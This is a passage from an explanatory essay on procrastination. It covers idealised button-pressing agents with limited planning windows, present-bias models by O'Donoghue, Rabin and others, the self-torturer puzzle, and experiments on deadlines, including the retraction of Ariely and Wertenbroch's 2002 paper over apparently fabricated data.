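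- At step 2, it compares 2 now with 3 at the next step, so it waits again.
- At step 3, it counts steps 3, 4 and 5. Its next press would come at step 6, which it doesn't count. Waiting is therefore worth 0, and it presses.

The agent's only consistent policies are to press at every third step, starting at step 1, 2 or 3. If it would press at some step, it would wait at the two steps before that and press at the step before those, because the next press would then be too far away to count. So it always presses within the first three steps. With a window of n steps, the same argument shows that the agent presses by step n. This improves on unlimited foresight, under which the agent with the prize of t had no consistent policy.

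The claim also holds for the original button. The agent may leave the button to a successor within its window, but if it correctly foresees that no successor in that window will press it, the agent has to press it itself.

Suppose instead that the agent makes the best plan for its three-step window, assumes it will carry that plan out, and plans again at every step. At step 1 it plans to press at step 3, and at step 2 it plans to press at step 4. This continues indefinitely, so it never presses, like Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a two-step window. The agent is forced to press only if its window is a single step, because any longer window lets it keep planning to press later. An agent that counts 1,000 steps, for example, always plans to press 999 steps later.

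With the original button, pressing at any of the three steps in the window looks equally good to the replanning agent. It presses at once if it breaks ties in favour of acting sooner, and waits forever if it breaks them in favour of acting later.

The two agents have the same preferences and window, but the second goes wrong because it judges waiting by a plan that it will drop one step later. A designer can prevent this by letting the agent replan only when its window has run out. The agent then plans at step 1 to press at step 3, and does so. The designer could also add an exponential discount. With γ = 0.9 and a window of five steps, the replanning agent at first plans to press at step 5, then at step 6, and so on. Once its window reaches steps 9 and 10, no later step looks better, so it presses at one of them.

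## People who always plan to start tomorrow

The replanning agent in the last section always had a plan to press the button and dropped it one step later. People do this too. The economist George Akerlof described his own case in a lecture, *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991). He was living in India for a year when his friend Joseph Stiglitz, also an economist, visited and had to leave behind a box of clothes. Akerlof was to post it to the United States, which he expected to take a full day's work. Every morning for over eight months, he decided to send it the next morning. He eventually put the box in with the luggage of another friend who was moving home.

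Akerlof thought he had waited because a sacrifice seems larger than it is when it has to be made today. Whatever else he might do that day seemed pressing, while his plans for later in the week were vague, so giving up a day always looked like a bigger sacrifice today than it would tomorrow. He connected this with research on salience, the tendency to give vivid things too much weight. In one experiment, psychology students who heard a panel discuss some courses relied on the ratings more than students who saw only the averages, although the panel's ratings matched those averages. The experiment tested vivid information, though, so applying its result to sacrifices that are close in time requires a further inference.

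Each morning's decision to wait did little harm, since Stiglitz only went one more day without his clothes. Akerlof's main point was that many small losses like this can add up to a large one, even for an intelligent and well-informed person.

The blog post *Akerlof on Procrastination* (2025), a critique that quotes the lecture at length, argues that waiting was sensible because posting a parcel from India was slow and uncertain, and sooner or later some acquaintance would be flying home. This may well be a good reason to keep the box, but it doesn't explain Akerlof's plans. If he had been waiting for a traveller, he wouldn't have decided every morning to post the box the next day. He kept making a plan and dropping it, which is the sign of procrastination whether or not the delay turned out well.

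### A single weight on everything after today

The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin study this kind of delay with a model that gives today a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of β. A person whose β is below 1 has a present bias. The full model also includes exponential discounting, which we leave out for now. The model is a simplified relative of hyperbolic discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how much people care about later generations, and David Laibson applied it to self-control in 1994.

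Suppose a task takes 6 units of effort on the day somebody does it, and each day's delay adds 1 unit to that effort. The table shows how this looks today to a person with β = 0.5.

| When she does the task | Real cost | How it feels today |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 | 6 |
| Tomorrow | 7 | 3.5 |
| In 3 days | 9 | 4.5 |
| In 5 days | 11 | 5.5 |
| In 6 days | 12 | 6 |
| In 7 days | 13 | 6.5 |

Doing the task tomorrow looks best to her, so she leaves it today if she expects to do it then. The next day, she can't undo the delay so far, and she faces the same choice between that day and the following one. She waits again, and never does the task. After eight months, the harm from the delay adds up to about 240, forty times the burden of doing the task.

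*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) gives the general condition. The person waits whenever (b − 1)c is more than x, where c is the cost of the task, x is the cost of each day's delay, and b is 1/β. In the example, (b − 1)c is 6 and x is 1, so a much smaller bias would be enough. Near the threshold, a slight difference in bias can determine whether she ever does the task. With β = 0.85, tomorrow's 7 feels like 5.95, which is less than today's 6, so she still waits forever. With β = 0.9, it feels like 6.3, so she does the task at once.

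Akerlof could take the box home for free when he left, so his own problem had an end date. With the numbers above, posting the box stops being worthwhile six days before departure, since it would then save at most six days' delay at a cost of 6. From then on, even an unbiased person would wait.

Kleinberg and Oren also asked which tasks make a present-biased person waste the most effort. They represent a task as a network of steps, each requiring some effort, and let the person choose her route again at every step. They prove that if her total effort is many times the minimum, the network must contain, roughly speaking, a large copy of Akerlof's parcel problem. So in their model, all the worst cases come from this kind of repeated delay.

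The same bias can make people abandon a task halfway. In one of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a project has a first stage that takes 1 unit of effort, a second that takes 4, and a reward worth 7 at the end. With β = 0.5, the project looks worthwhile at the start, because the total effort feels like 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward feels like 3.5. Once the person has finished the first stage, the second feels like the full 4 that day, while the reward still feels like 3.5. She gives up and gets no reward for the work she has done.

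### What foresight changes

The person who waits forever is naive, meaning that she expects to act tomorrow the way she now wants to act then. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person sophisticated if she has the same bias but knows that she will still have it tomorrow. A sophisticated person puts off the task only if she can predict a day when she will actually do it and that day is soon enough.

According to the table, a delay of up to five days feels better than acting now, and a delay of six days feels just as bad as acting now. If she acts when the two feel equal, her only consistent policies are to act on every sixth day, starting on one of the first six. On each of those days, putting the task off would mean a six-day delay, so she does it. She finishes within six days and loses at most 5 by delaying. If she instead waited when the two felt equal, she would finish within seven. The agent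 with a three-step window and correct foresight behaved the same way when it pressed at every third step.

Most people are probably somewhere between these extremes. They know they have a problem with self-control but underestimate it. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a small underestimate can be enough to cause endless delay. Suppose the person's β is 0.5, but she believes it will be 0.55 from tomorrow on:

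1. With β = 0.55, a delay of five days would feel like 0.55 × 11 = 6.05, which is worse than acting at once.
2. She therefore expects that her later self will tolerate at most four days' delay, and so will act at least once in every five days.
3. If she leaves the task today, she expects to do it in five days at the latest.
4. Today, a delay of five days feels like 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, which is better than 6, so she waits.
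5. The same reasoning applies every day, so she never does the task.

If she believed her β would be 0.52, she would expect to tolerate five days' delay in future, as she does now. Then on some day she would predict a delay of six days, more than she would tolerate, and she would do the task. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that however slight a person's over-optimism, there is some task she will put off forever. They think economists should therefore be careful about assuming complete foresight, even if most people have a good deal of it.

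When the task has a deadline, a foresighted person can reason backwards from it. In an example from *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999), a person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss the film showing that day. The four films, in order, are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. Without any bias, she would write the report on the first Saturday and miss the worst film.

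With β = 0.5, the naive person puts off the report three times. On the first Saturday, missing a film worth 3 feels worse than missing one worth 5 the next week, which feels like a loss of 2.5. She delays for the same reason when the choice is between 5 and 8, and again when it is between 8 and 13, so she misses the best film. The foresighted person knows that she would put off the report on the third Saturday. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean missing the film worth 13, which feels like a loss of 6.5, so she prefers to miss the one worth 5. Because she knows on the first Saturday that she will write the report on the second, she goes to the cinema first.

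Foresight can also do harm when the pleasure is immediate and the drawback comes later. Suppose the same person has a single free ticket for one of the four films. The naive person sees the film worth 8, because until the third Saturday she believes she will hold out for the best one. The foresighted person knows she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would use the ticket rather than wait for a film that feels worth only 4. Knowing that too, she uses it on the first Saturday and sees the worst film. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that even a tiny bias can cause large losses for naive people but not for foresighted ones when the task is unpleasant, and that the reverse is true when the pleasure is immediate.

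### How a better option can stop all action

So far the person has had only one task. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that giving a naive person a second, better option can stop her from doing either.

Suppose her roof leaks, and each day of leaking costs 3. She can patch it for 2. With β = 0.5, patching it tomorrow would feel like it costs half of 2 + 3, or 2.5, so she patches it today. Now suppose she could instead replace the roof, which costs 10 on the day but also brings later benefits worth 20.

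| Option | How the net cost feels today |
|---|---|
| Patch today | 2 |
| Patch tomorrow | 2.5 |
| Replace today | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Replace tomorrow | half of (10 + 3 − 20) = −3.5 |

Replacing the roof tomorrow now looks like by far the best option. She makes that plan every day, and the roof keeps leaking. A person with complete foresight and the same choice would replace the roof within four days. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that extra options can never cause such a person to delay forever.

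The naive person chooses what to do by its long-run benefits, which favour the new roof. But she decides whether to do it today mostly by comparing the cost of the job with the loss from one more day's delay. For a large job, the cost tends to outweigh that loss, so she puts it off.

For the same reason, people may put off important things more than unimportant ones. If the new roof brought benefits worth only 5, she wouldn't bother with it and would patch the leak today. If the benefits rise to 20, she plans to replace the roof tomorrow instead, and so does nothing. But if the leak cost 12 a day, replacing the roof tomorrow would feel worse than replacing it today, and she would do it at once. And if she has only one option, making it more important can't make her more likely to put it off. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a naive or partly naive person who is patient enough about the long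 run will put a task off forever if more effort on it always brings some further benefit, but less and less of it.

Their example is retirement saving. A person has $10,000 in an account that pays 1 per cent interest, and could easily move it to one that pays 6 per cent. Over thirty years, this would leave her with about $57,400 instead of $13,500. But she thinks she could find an account that pays 6.2 per cent if she did some research, which would earn her about $3,300 more. She may put off the research for years while her money stays in the 1 per cent account.

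The basic model assumes that the person can do only one of the tasks, and only once. In practice she could patch the roof now and replace it later, or move her savings twice. The result therefore fits best where people believe they have to get something right the first time.

### Delay without present bias

Some philosophers think a person can put things off forever without valuing the present more than the future. Their standard example comes from Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings numbered from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he can turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week he is better off taking the money. At the high settings, he is in so much pain that he would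 gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

The self-torturer prefers each setting to the one before, but he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so his preferences are circular. He needs only a thousand steps to end up worse off than when he started, whereas the agent with the growing prize needs infinitely many.

In *Understanding Procrastination* (2007), Chrisoula Andreou uses the puzzle to explain delay. She argues that preference loops, whether lasting or short-lived, support genuine procrastination. Somebody who wants to write a book can take today off without noticeably affecting it. The same is true every day, but if she takes every day off, there will be no book. This can happen without her overvaluing today's leisure, since even a slight preference for it outweighs the negligible effect of one day's work.

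This differs from the parcel example, where each day's delay caused a definite loss that an unbiased person would have avoided. A person without present bias may still ignore losses too small to notice, just as the agent in the last section accepted any plan within 1 per cent of the best.

One objection to Quinn's puzzle is that the self-torturer is wrong to think every step is worth taking. If he would give back all $10 million to escape the pain at the top of the dial, then the pain added by each of the thousand steps must be, on average, at least as bad for him as losing $10,000. Some steps must therefore leave him worse off, even if he can't tell which. This objection is strong if pain can grow without his noticing, but weaker if a pain is only as bad as it feels.

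Quinn's own solution is for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. As with the growing prize, he would have to pick a point without a reason to prefer it to the next one, and turn down a gain when he reached it.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman offer a different answer in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012). A vague project has no definite moment of completion, such as writing a good book or living without much pain. On their view, somebody with such a project must do enough for it over time, but there may be no particular moment at which she has to act. The self-torturer may stop at many settings, even though at each he would prefer to go up one more. If he never stops, he has failed to pursue his own goal, although we can't point to one turn of the dial as the mistake. This conflicts with the view of Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne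 that a series of choices can't be irrational if each choice in it is rational.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's account describes the would-be author's failure well. She has reason to work on some days when a day off would be more pleasant, and she doesn't need to show that today is one of the days that count. But the account is less help to her in deciding when to begin, because on any morning she can truthfully say that starting the next day would also be acceptable.

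### Difficult choices and the fear of looking incompetent

Most economists treat procrastination and impatience as two aspects of the same phenomenon, according to *Procrastination and Impatience*. Psychologists have looked for other causes, partly because people who procrastinate often feel anxious and guilty about it.

*A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* argues that discounting captures the impulsive side of procrastination but doesn't explain well which tasks people put off, why this often feels bad and when they finally start. In its model, an agent decides how much effort to put into a task and learns from its progress how hard the task is and how competent it is. The agent incurs an extra penalty whenever it has to lower its opinion of its own competence. This gives it a reason to hold back, because slow progress after little effort is weaker evidence of low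 ability than slow progress after a lot of effort. The model reproduces typical patterns in how people delay and how they feel about it, so a fear of looking incompetent could produce these patterns, though other causes might too.

In *Modeling procrastination as rational metareasoning about task effort*, Jagga, Srinivasan and Srivastava propose that people put off tasks that involve difficult choices. Their model treats a task as a series of decisions, and the person gathers evidence for each one until she has enough. When the evidence is weak, taking longer hardly helps. In their simulations, doubling the time spent on such a task reduced the error rate only from 40 to 35 per cent, whereas with strong evidence a quarter more time cut the error rate by more than half. So it can be reasonable to make weak-evidence choices quickly and with less care. Jagga and colleagues suggest that people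 wait until time pressure makes them willing to do this.

To test the idea, 36 university students searched a grid of covered cells for the one with the largest reward. In the easy grids, rewards rose towards that cell, so the students could work out which way to go. The hard grids had few such clues. The grids also came in two sizes, so that the task could be made longer without making each choice harder. After each search, the students rated on a five-point scale how likely they would be to procrastinate on the task.

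Difficult choices raised these ratings much more clearly than large grids did. The data favoured an effect of choice difficulty by a factor of about 25,000, compared with less than 5 for grid size. Students also tended to give higher ratings when they had stopped to think more often than on their previous attempt at the same kind of grid. But the ratings were predictions of their own delay, made after a short game, and the experiment didn't measure whether they actually put anything off. It also didn't measure present bias, so it can't show which of the two causes matters more.

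Jagga and colleagues also argue that people wouldn't feel guilty if they were choosing the most rewarding activity at every moment. This is a good objection to treating procrastination as plain impatience, but a weaker one against O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive person, who breaks a plan every day and may well regret it.

### Trusting tomorrow's self

The naive person and the button agent both leave the task to a later self that will also put it off, but they make different mistakes. The button agent's successor has the same goal, and the agent's mistake is to trust its successor's reasoning. The naive person is wrong about what her later self will want, since she expects it to mind tomorrow's effort as little as she does today.

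If she expects to do the task tomorrow, she will also know by tomorrow night whether she was right. The partly naive person has to wait only five days to find out. But waiting can never refute the button agent's belief that somebody will press the button at some step.

The naive person does mind delay, because each day makes her worse off and she would rather have done the task already. This affects which remedies work. Discounting makes the button agent press at once because it gets the benefit sooner, but it can make a person put off an unpleasant task because acting sooner brings the unpleasantness sooner. The person with β = 0.9 did her task immediately because tomorrow's unpleasantness of 7 felt like 6.3. If she also has an exponential discount of 0.9 a day, it feels like 5.67, and she puts the task off.

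It is therefore puzzling that people don't learn more from their broken plans. O'Donoghue and Rabin think people do learn to some extent, but tend not to apply general lessons to the case in front of them. Someone may know that she always underestimates how long projects take and still be too optimistic about the current one.

Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, show that people may also put off learning about their own self-control. In their model, a person doesn't know whether she will have a self-control problem in the future. She can find out for certain by spending a period on it, but she can't work on the task during that period. She may decide in every period to find out later, and so never find out or do the task.

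This can happen even if learning takes nothing but time. What she learns will change what she does later, and she may not want that change to come so soon. When learning takes only time, the result requires a kind of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting, under which her future selves would disagree with one another. It doesn't hold in the simple model with a single β, where the only disagreement is between today's self and all the later ones.

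Christensen and Murooka describe a person choosing between university and an apprenticeship. She would go to university now if she knew she had good self-control, and start the apprenticeship if she knew she didn't. She thinks her self-control will probably be good from next year on, so she plans to go to university then. She may make the same plan every year and never start either.

The model assumes that she never revises her opinion of herself unless she decides to. Many people would surely notice that they keep putting a task off after breaking the same plan two hundred mornings in a row. But someone who has learned this about one task may still start the next with her old confidence and have to learn it again.

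## Experiments with deadlines for people

An idealised agent that has bound itself to a date acts on that date by definition. But a person may miss her deadline, or hand in worse work than she would have with more time, so only experiments can show whether deadlines help people. The best-known experiments turned out to be unreliable. *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) reported that people did best with evenly spaced deadlines, less well with deadlines they chose themselves, and worst with a single deadline at the end. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, after other researchers found signs that somebody had altered the data.

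### What the 2002 paper reported

One of the paper's two main studies took place in a semester-long course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where 99 professionals each had to write three short papers. The 48 students in one section had to hand in a paper at the end of each third of the course. The 51 students in the other section chose their own deadlines at the start and couldn't change them. They lost 1 per cent of a paper's grade for each day it was late.

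These students had good reasons to choose the last day for all three papers. They could still hand in their work early, and they got no feedback before the course ended. Yet only 27 per cent chose the last day for all three. On average, the students set their deadlines about 42, 26 and 10 days before the end of the course. The section with fixed deadlines got higher grades, averaging about 89 compared with 86 for the students who chose their own.

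In the other main study, 60 students each had three weeks to proofread three texts of about ten pages each. A computer program had generated the texts, which were grammatical but meaningless imitations of postmodern theory, and the experimenters had added 100 errors to each. Students earned 10 cents for every error they found and lost $1 for every day they were late. The table shows the reported results.

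| Deadlines | Errors found, out of 300 | Days late | Time spent, by students' own estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text every 7 days | 136 | fewest | 84 minutes |
| Dates the student chose | in between | in between | 70 minutes |
| All three texts on day 21 | 71 | most | 51 minutes |

Ariely and Wertenbroch also reported that students who chose roughly evenly spaced deadlines did nearly as well as those whose deadlines were set for them. They concluded that people know they procrastinate and try to prevent it, but don't choose the best deadlines. This would fit O'Donoghue and Rabin's partly naive person, who knows she has a problem but underestimates it.

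### Evidence that the data are false

Ariely sent the data files in 2006 to Kyle Hyndman, then a doctoral student in economics. Three researchers who write the blog Data Colada later analysed them. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) describe four anomalies in the proofreading data:

- The average numbers of errors found with evenly spaced deadlines and with a single final deadline were 2.5 standard deviations apart. The average heights of men and women differ by only about 1.8.
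- In the group with a single final deadline, 18 of the 20 students had a "twin" who found exactly the same number of errors in each of the three texts. The twins' ID numbers were always ten apart.
- Students who did well on one text were hardly more likely to do well on another. The correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 when other researchers repeated the study.
- Only about 12 per cent of the students' time estimates were round numbers, which is close to what chance would produce. In the repeated study, 85 per cent were round.

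Simonsohn and colleagues couldn't find an innocent explanation for all of this and concluded that somebody had tampered with the data or made them up.

*Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* examines the grades from the course. In the section with fixed deadlines, every final grade was a simple average of five parts. In the section where students set their own deadlines, this was true of 36 students, but the other 13 had grades that differed from the average by a whole number of points, such as 4, 10 or 20. Twelve of these 13 differences supported the claim that students who spread out their own deadlines did better. Without the differences, the students who spread out their deadlines averaged 84.9, clearly below the 88.8 of the section with fixed deadlines. The claim doesn't appear in a 2001 version of the original paper. It was added after a reviewer asked for evidence of this kind.

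The overall gap between the two sections remains after the 13 grades are corrected, but it is weak evidence for deadlines. The experimenters assigned whole sections, not individual students, to the two conditions, so any other difference between the sections could have caused the gap.

Wertenbroch found the evidence of tampering convincing and wrote that "much or all of the data" are false. In July 2026 he asked the journal to retract the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged serious anomalies but said that neither his records nor his memory were good enough to answer questions about them.

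### Repeating the proofreading study

Hyndman had meanwhile repeated the proofreading study with Alberto Bisin, another economist. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2025) describes their experiment with 124 people at a large public university in the United States. Hyndman and Bisin used the same text generator and three-week period, but doubled the pay and penalties and had people submit their work online.

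Of the people who could set their own deadlines, about 93 per cent set an early deadline for each of the first two texts, and 89 per cent set one for the third. On average, these deadlines fell 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the final date.

The deadlines had no measurable effect on the number of errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Only about two in five people submitted all three texts, whereas everybody did in the original data. People with evenly spaced deadlines submitted 52 per cent of their texts, more than the other two groups, but the difference could be due to chance. In an earlier run with 120 people, which Hyndman and Bisin describe in a 2024 draft of the paper, the group with evenly spaced deadlines submitted the fewest texts.

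In that earlier run, 51 people never submitted even the first text. Of these, 19 never logged in after the introductory meeting. The other 32 looked at the text, and 19 of them completed at least a page. They could have submitted everything unfinished with about 30 clicks and collected another $5. Hyndman and Bisin suggest that they may have meant to come back later, or felt uneasy about taking money for work they hadn't done. If they meant to come back, they behaved like the naive person who always plans to start tomorrow. But some may have decided the job wasn't worth it, since Hyndman and Bisin themselves found the texts frustrating to read.

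Hyndman and Bisin used the original data to choose a sample size that would very likely detect an effect as large as the one in the 2002 paper. That effect was implausibly large, so their result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. FORRT's public register of replications lists no other attempt to repeat the study in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*.

### When deadlines lower completion

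In two other experiments, people finished less when they had deadlines along the way. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) report one of them in *Field and online experiments on self-control*. As Hyndman and Bisin summarise it, participants had to study for 75 hours in a particular place over five weeks. They got $95 if they succeeded and nothing if they didn't. One group could divide the hours as it liked. The other also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks, which left less room to make up for a bad week. Over 60 per cent of the first group completed the task, compared with about 40 per cent of the group with weekly targets.

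Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, gave students tasks with no credit for partial work. They found a strong demand for self-imposed deadlines. A student who missed a deadline could no longer submit the task. In the final version of the study, published in 2020, students did worse with deadlines than without them. Bisin and Hyndman attribute this to students with deadlines leaving the work until shortly before the date, then running out of time because they had misjudged how hard it would be.

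A deadline can also do harm by removing the chance to do a task later, under better conditions. Suppose a person will do a task only on an easy day, and half of all days are easy:

- If she takes the first easy day that comes, she has a 75 per cent chance of finishing when she has two days and a chance of over 99 per cent when she has a week. An early deadline makes her less likely to finish.
- If she always waits for the last day, she has a 50 per cent chance with either deadline. An early deadline only makes her try sooner.
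- If she always waits for the last day and there isn't one, she never does the task. Any deadline would raise her chance of finishing from zero to 50 per cent.

The experimental results look like a mixture of the first two cases. Hyndman and Bisin conclude that intermediate deadlines make people complete tasks earlier but don't improve their performance overall.

Knowing the date may still help people plan. The preprint *The Timing of Suboptimality* reports an experiment in which people divided their time between a task that paid off immediately and one that paid off later. They came close to the best possible strategy when they knew how long they had. When the deadline was uncertain, they spent too much time on the immediate rewards early on and tried to make up for it too late. By contrast, the risk of a shutdown makes an idealised agent with a growing prize press the button sooner. The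 preprint compares known deadlines with uncertain ones, so it doesn't show that people do better with a deadline than without one.

### Delay with an end date

A deadline should help most when a person would otherwise have no final deadline, but none of these experiments tests that case. The proofreading studies lasted three weeks and the study task lasted five, and even the groups without intermediate deadlines had a final one. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding earlier deadlines to a final one. Akerlof kept his friend's box for over eight months, longer than any of these experiments lasted.

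The results of an experiment without a final date would be hard to interpret. The experimenters could count how many people had done the task after a month or a year, but they couldn't show that the rest would never do it, just as no finite number of steps can show that nobody will ever press the button. They would also have to distinguish people who still planned to do the task from people who had given up, but asking them about their plans might remind them to act.

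The small stakes are another limitation. Somebody who abandons three nonsense texts loses a few dollars and an evening's work, so her behavior is weak evidence of how she would treat her retirement savings or a book she wants to write.

The experiments give better evidence on whether people want deadlines than on whether deadlines work. Wertenbroch separates the two questions and argues that the demand for commitment is fairly robust, citing Hyndman and Bisin's replication and other researchers' studies of saving, giving up smoking and online gaming. People's willingness to accept a penalty for lateness is some evidence that they expect trouble with self-control, because a person without such trouble could plan to finish early and still be free to finish later. But this evidence isn't conclusive. Some people may set early dates because the experimenter's question suggests that they should,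 or because they are sure they will meet them and so don't expect to be penalized.

People also don't seem to choose the dates very carefully. In Hyndman and Bisin's earlier run, people in one session set their first deadline an average of 12.6 days before the final date, while those in another set it only 4.7 days before. The only difference Hyndman and Bisin could find between the sessions was that one was on a Friday and the other on a Tuesday.

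### Deadlines that people can move

Participants in these experiments could choose their deadlines but couldn't move them afterwards without a penalty. In everyday life, people often set deadlines that they can change whenever they like. The experiments don't test such deadlines directly, but if a fixed date with a penalty doesn't measurably improve performance, a date that people can freely change is unlikely to do so.

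The theory of present bias also predicts that a deadline will fail if people can move it. The person from the last section, who gives tomorrow half the weight of today, would postpone her deadline by a day each time it arrived, because tomorrow's 7 units of effort feel like only 3.5. The deadline would have no more effect than a plan to start tomorrow.

A penalty for moving the deadline could stop her, but how large it must be depends on when she pays it. If she pays immediately, anything above 2.5 units is enough, because waiting then feels worse than the 6 units of doing the task now. If she pays later, the penalty also gets only half its weight, so it has to be above 5. In Hyndman and Bisin's replication, the experimenters subtracted the lateness penalty of $2 a day from payments they made after the study had closed, so a present-biased participant would have felt only part of it.
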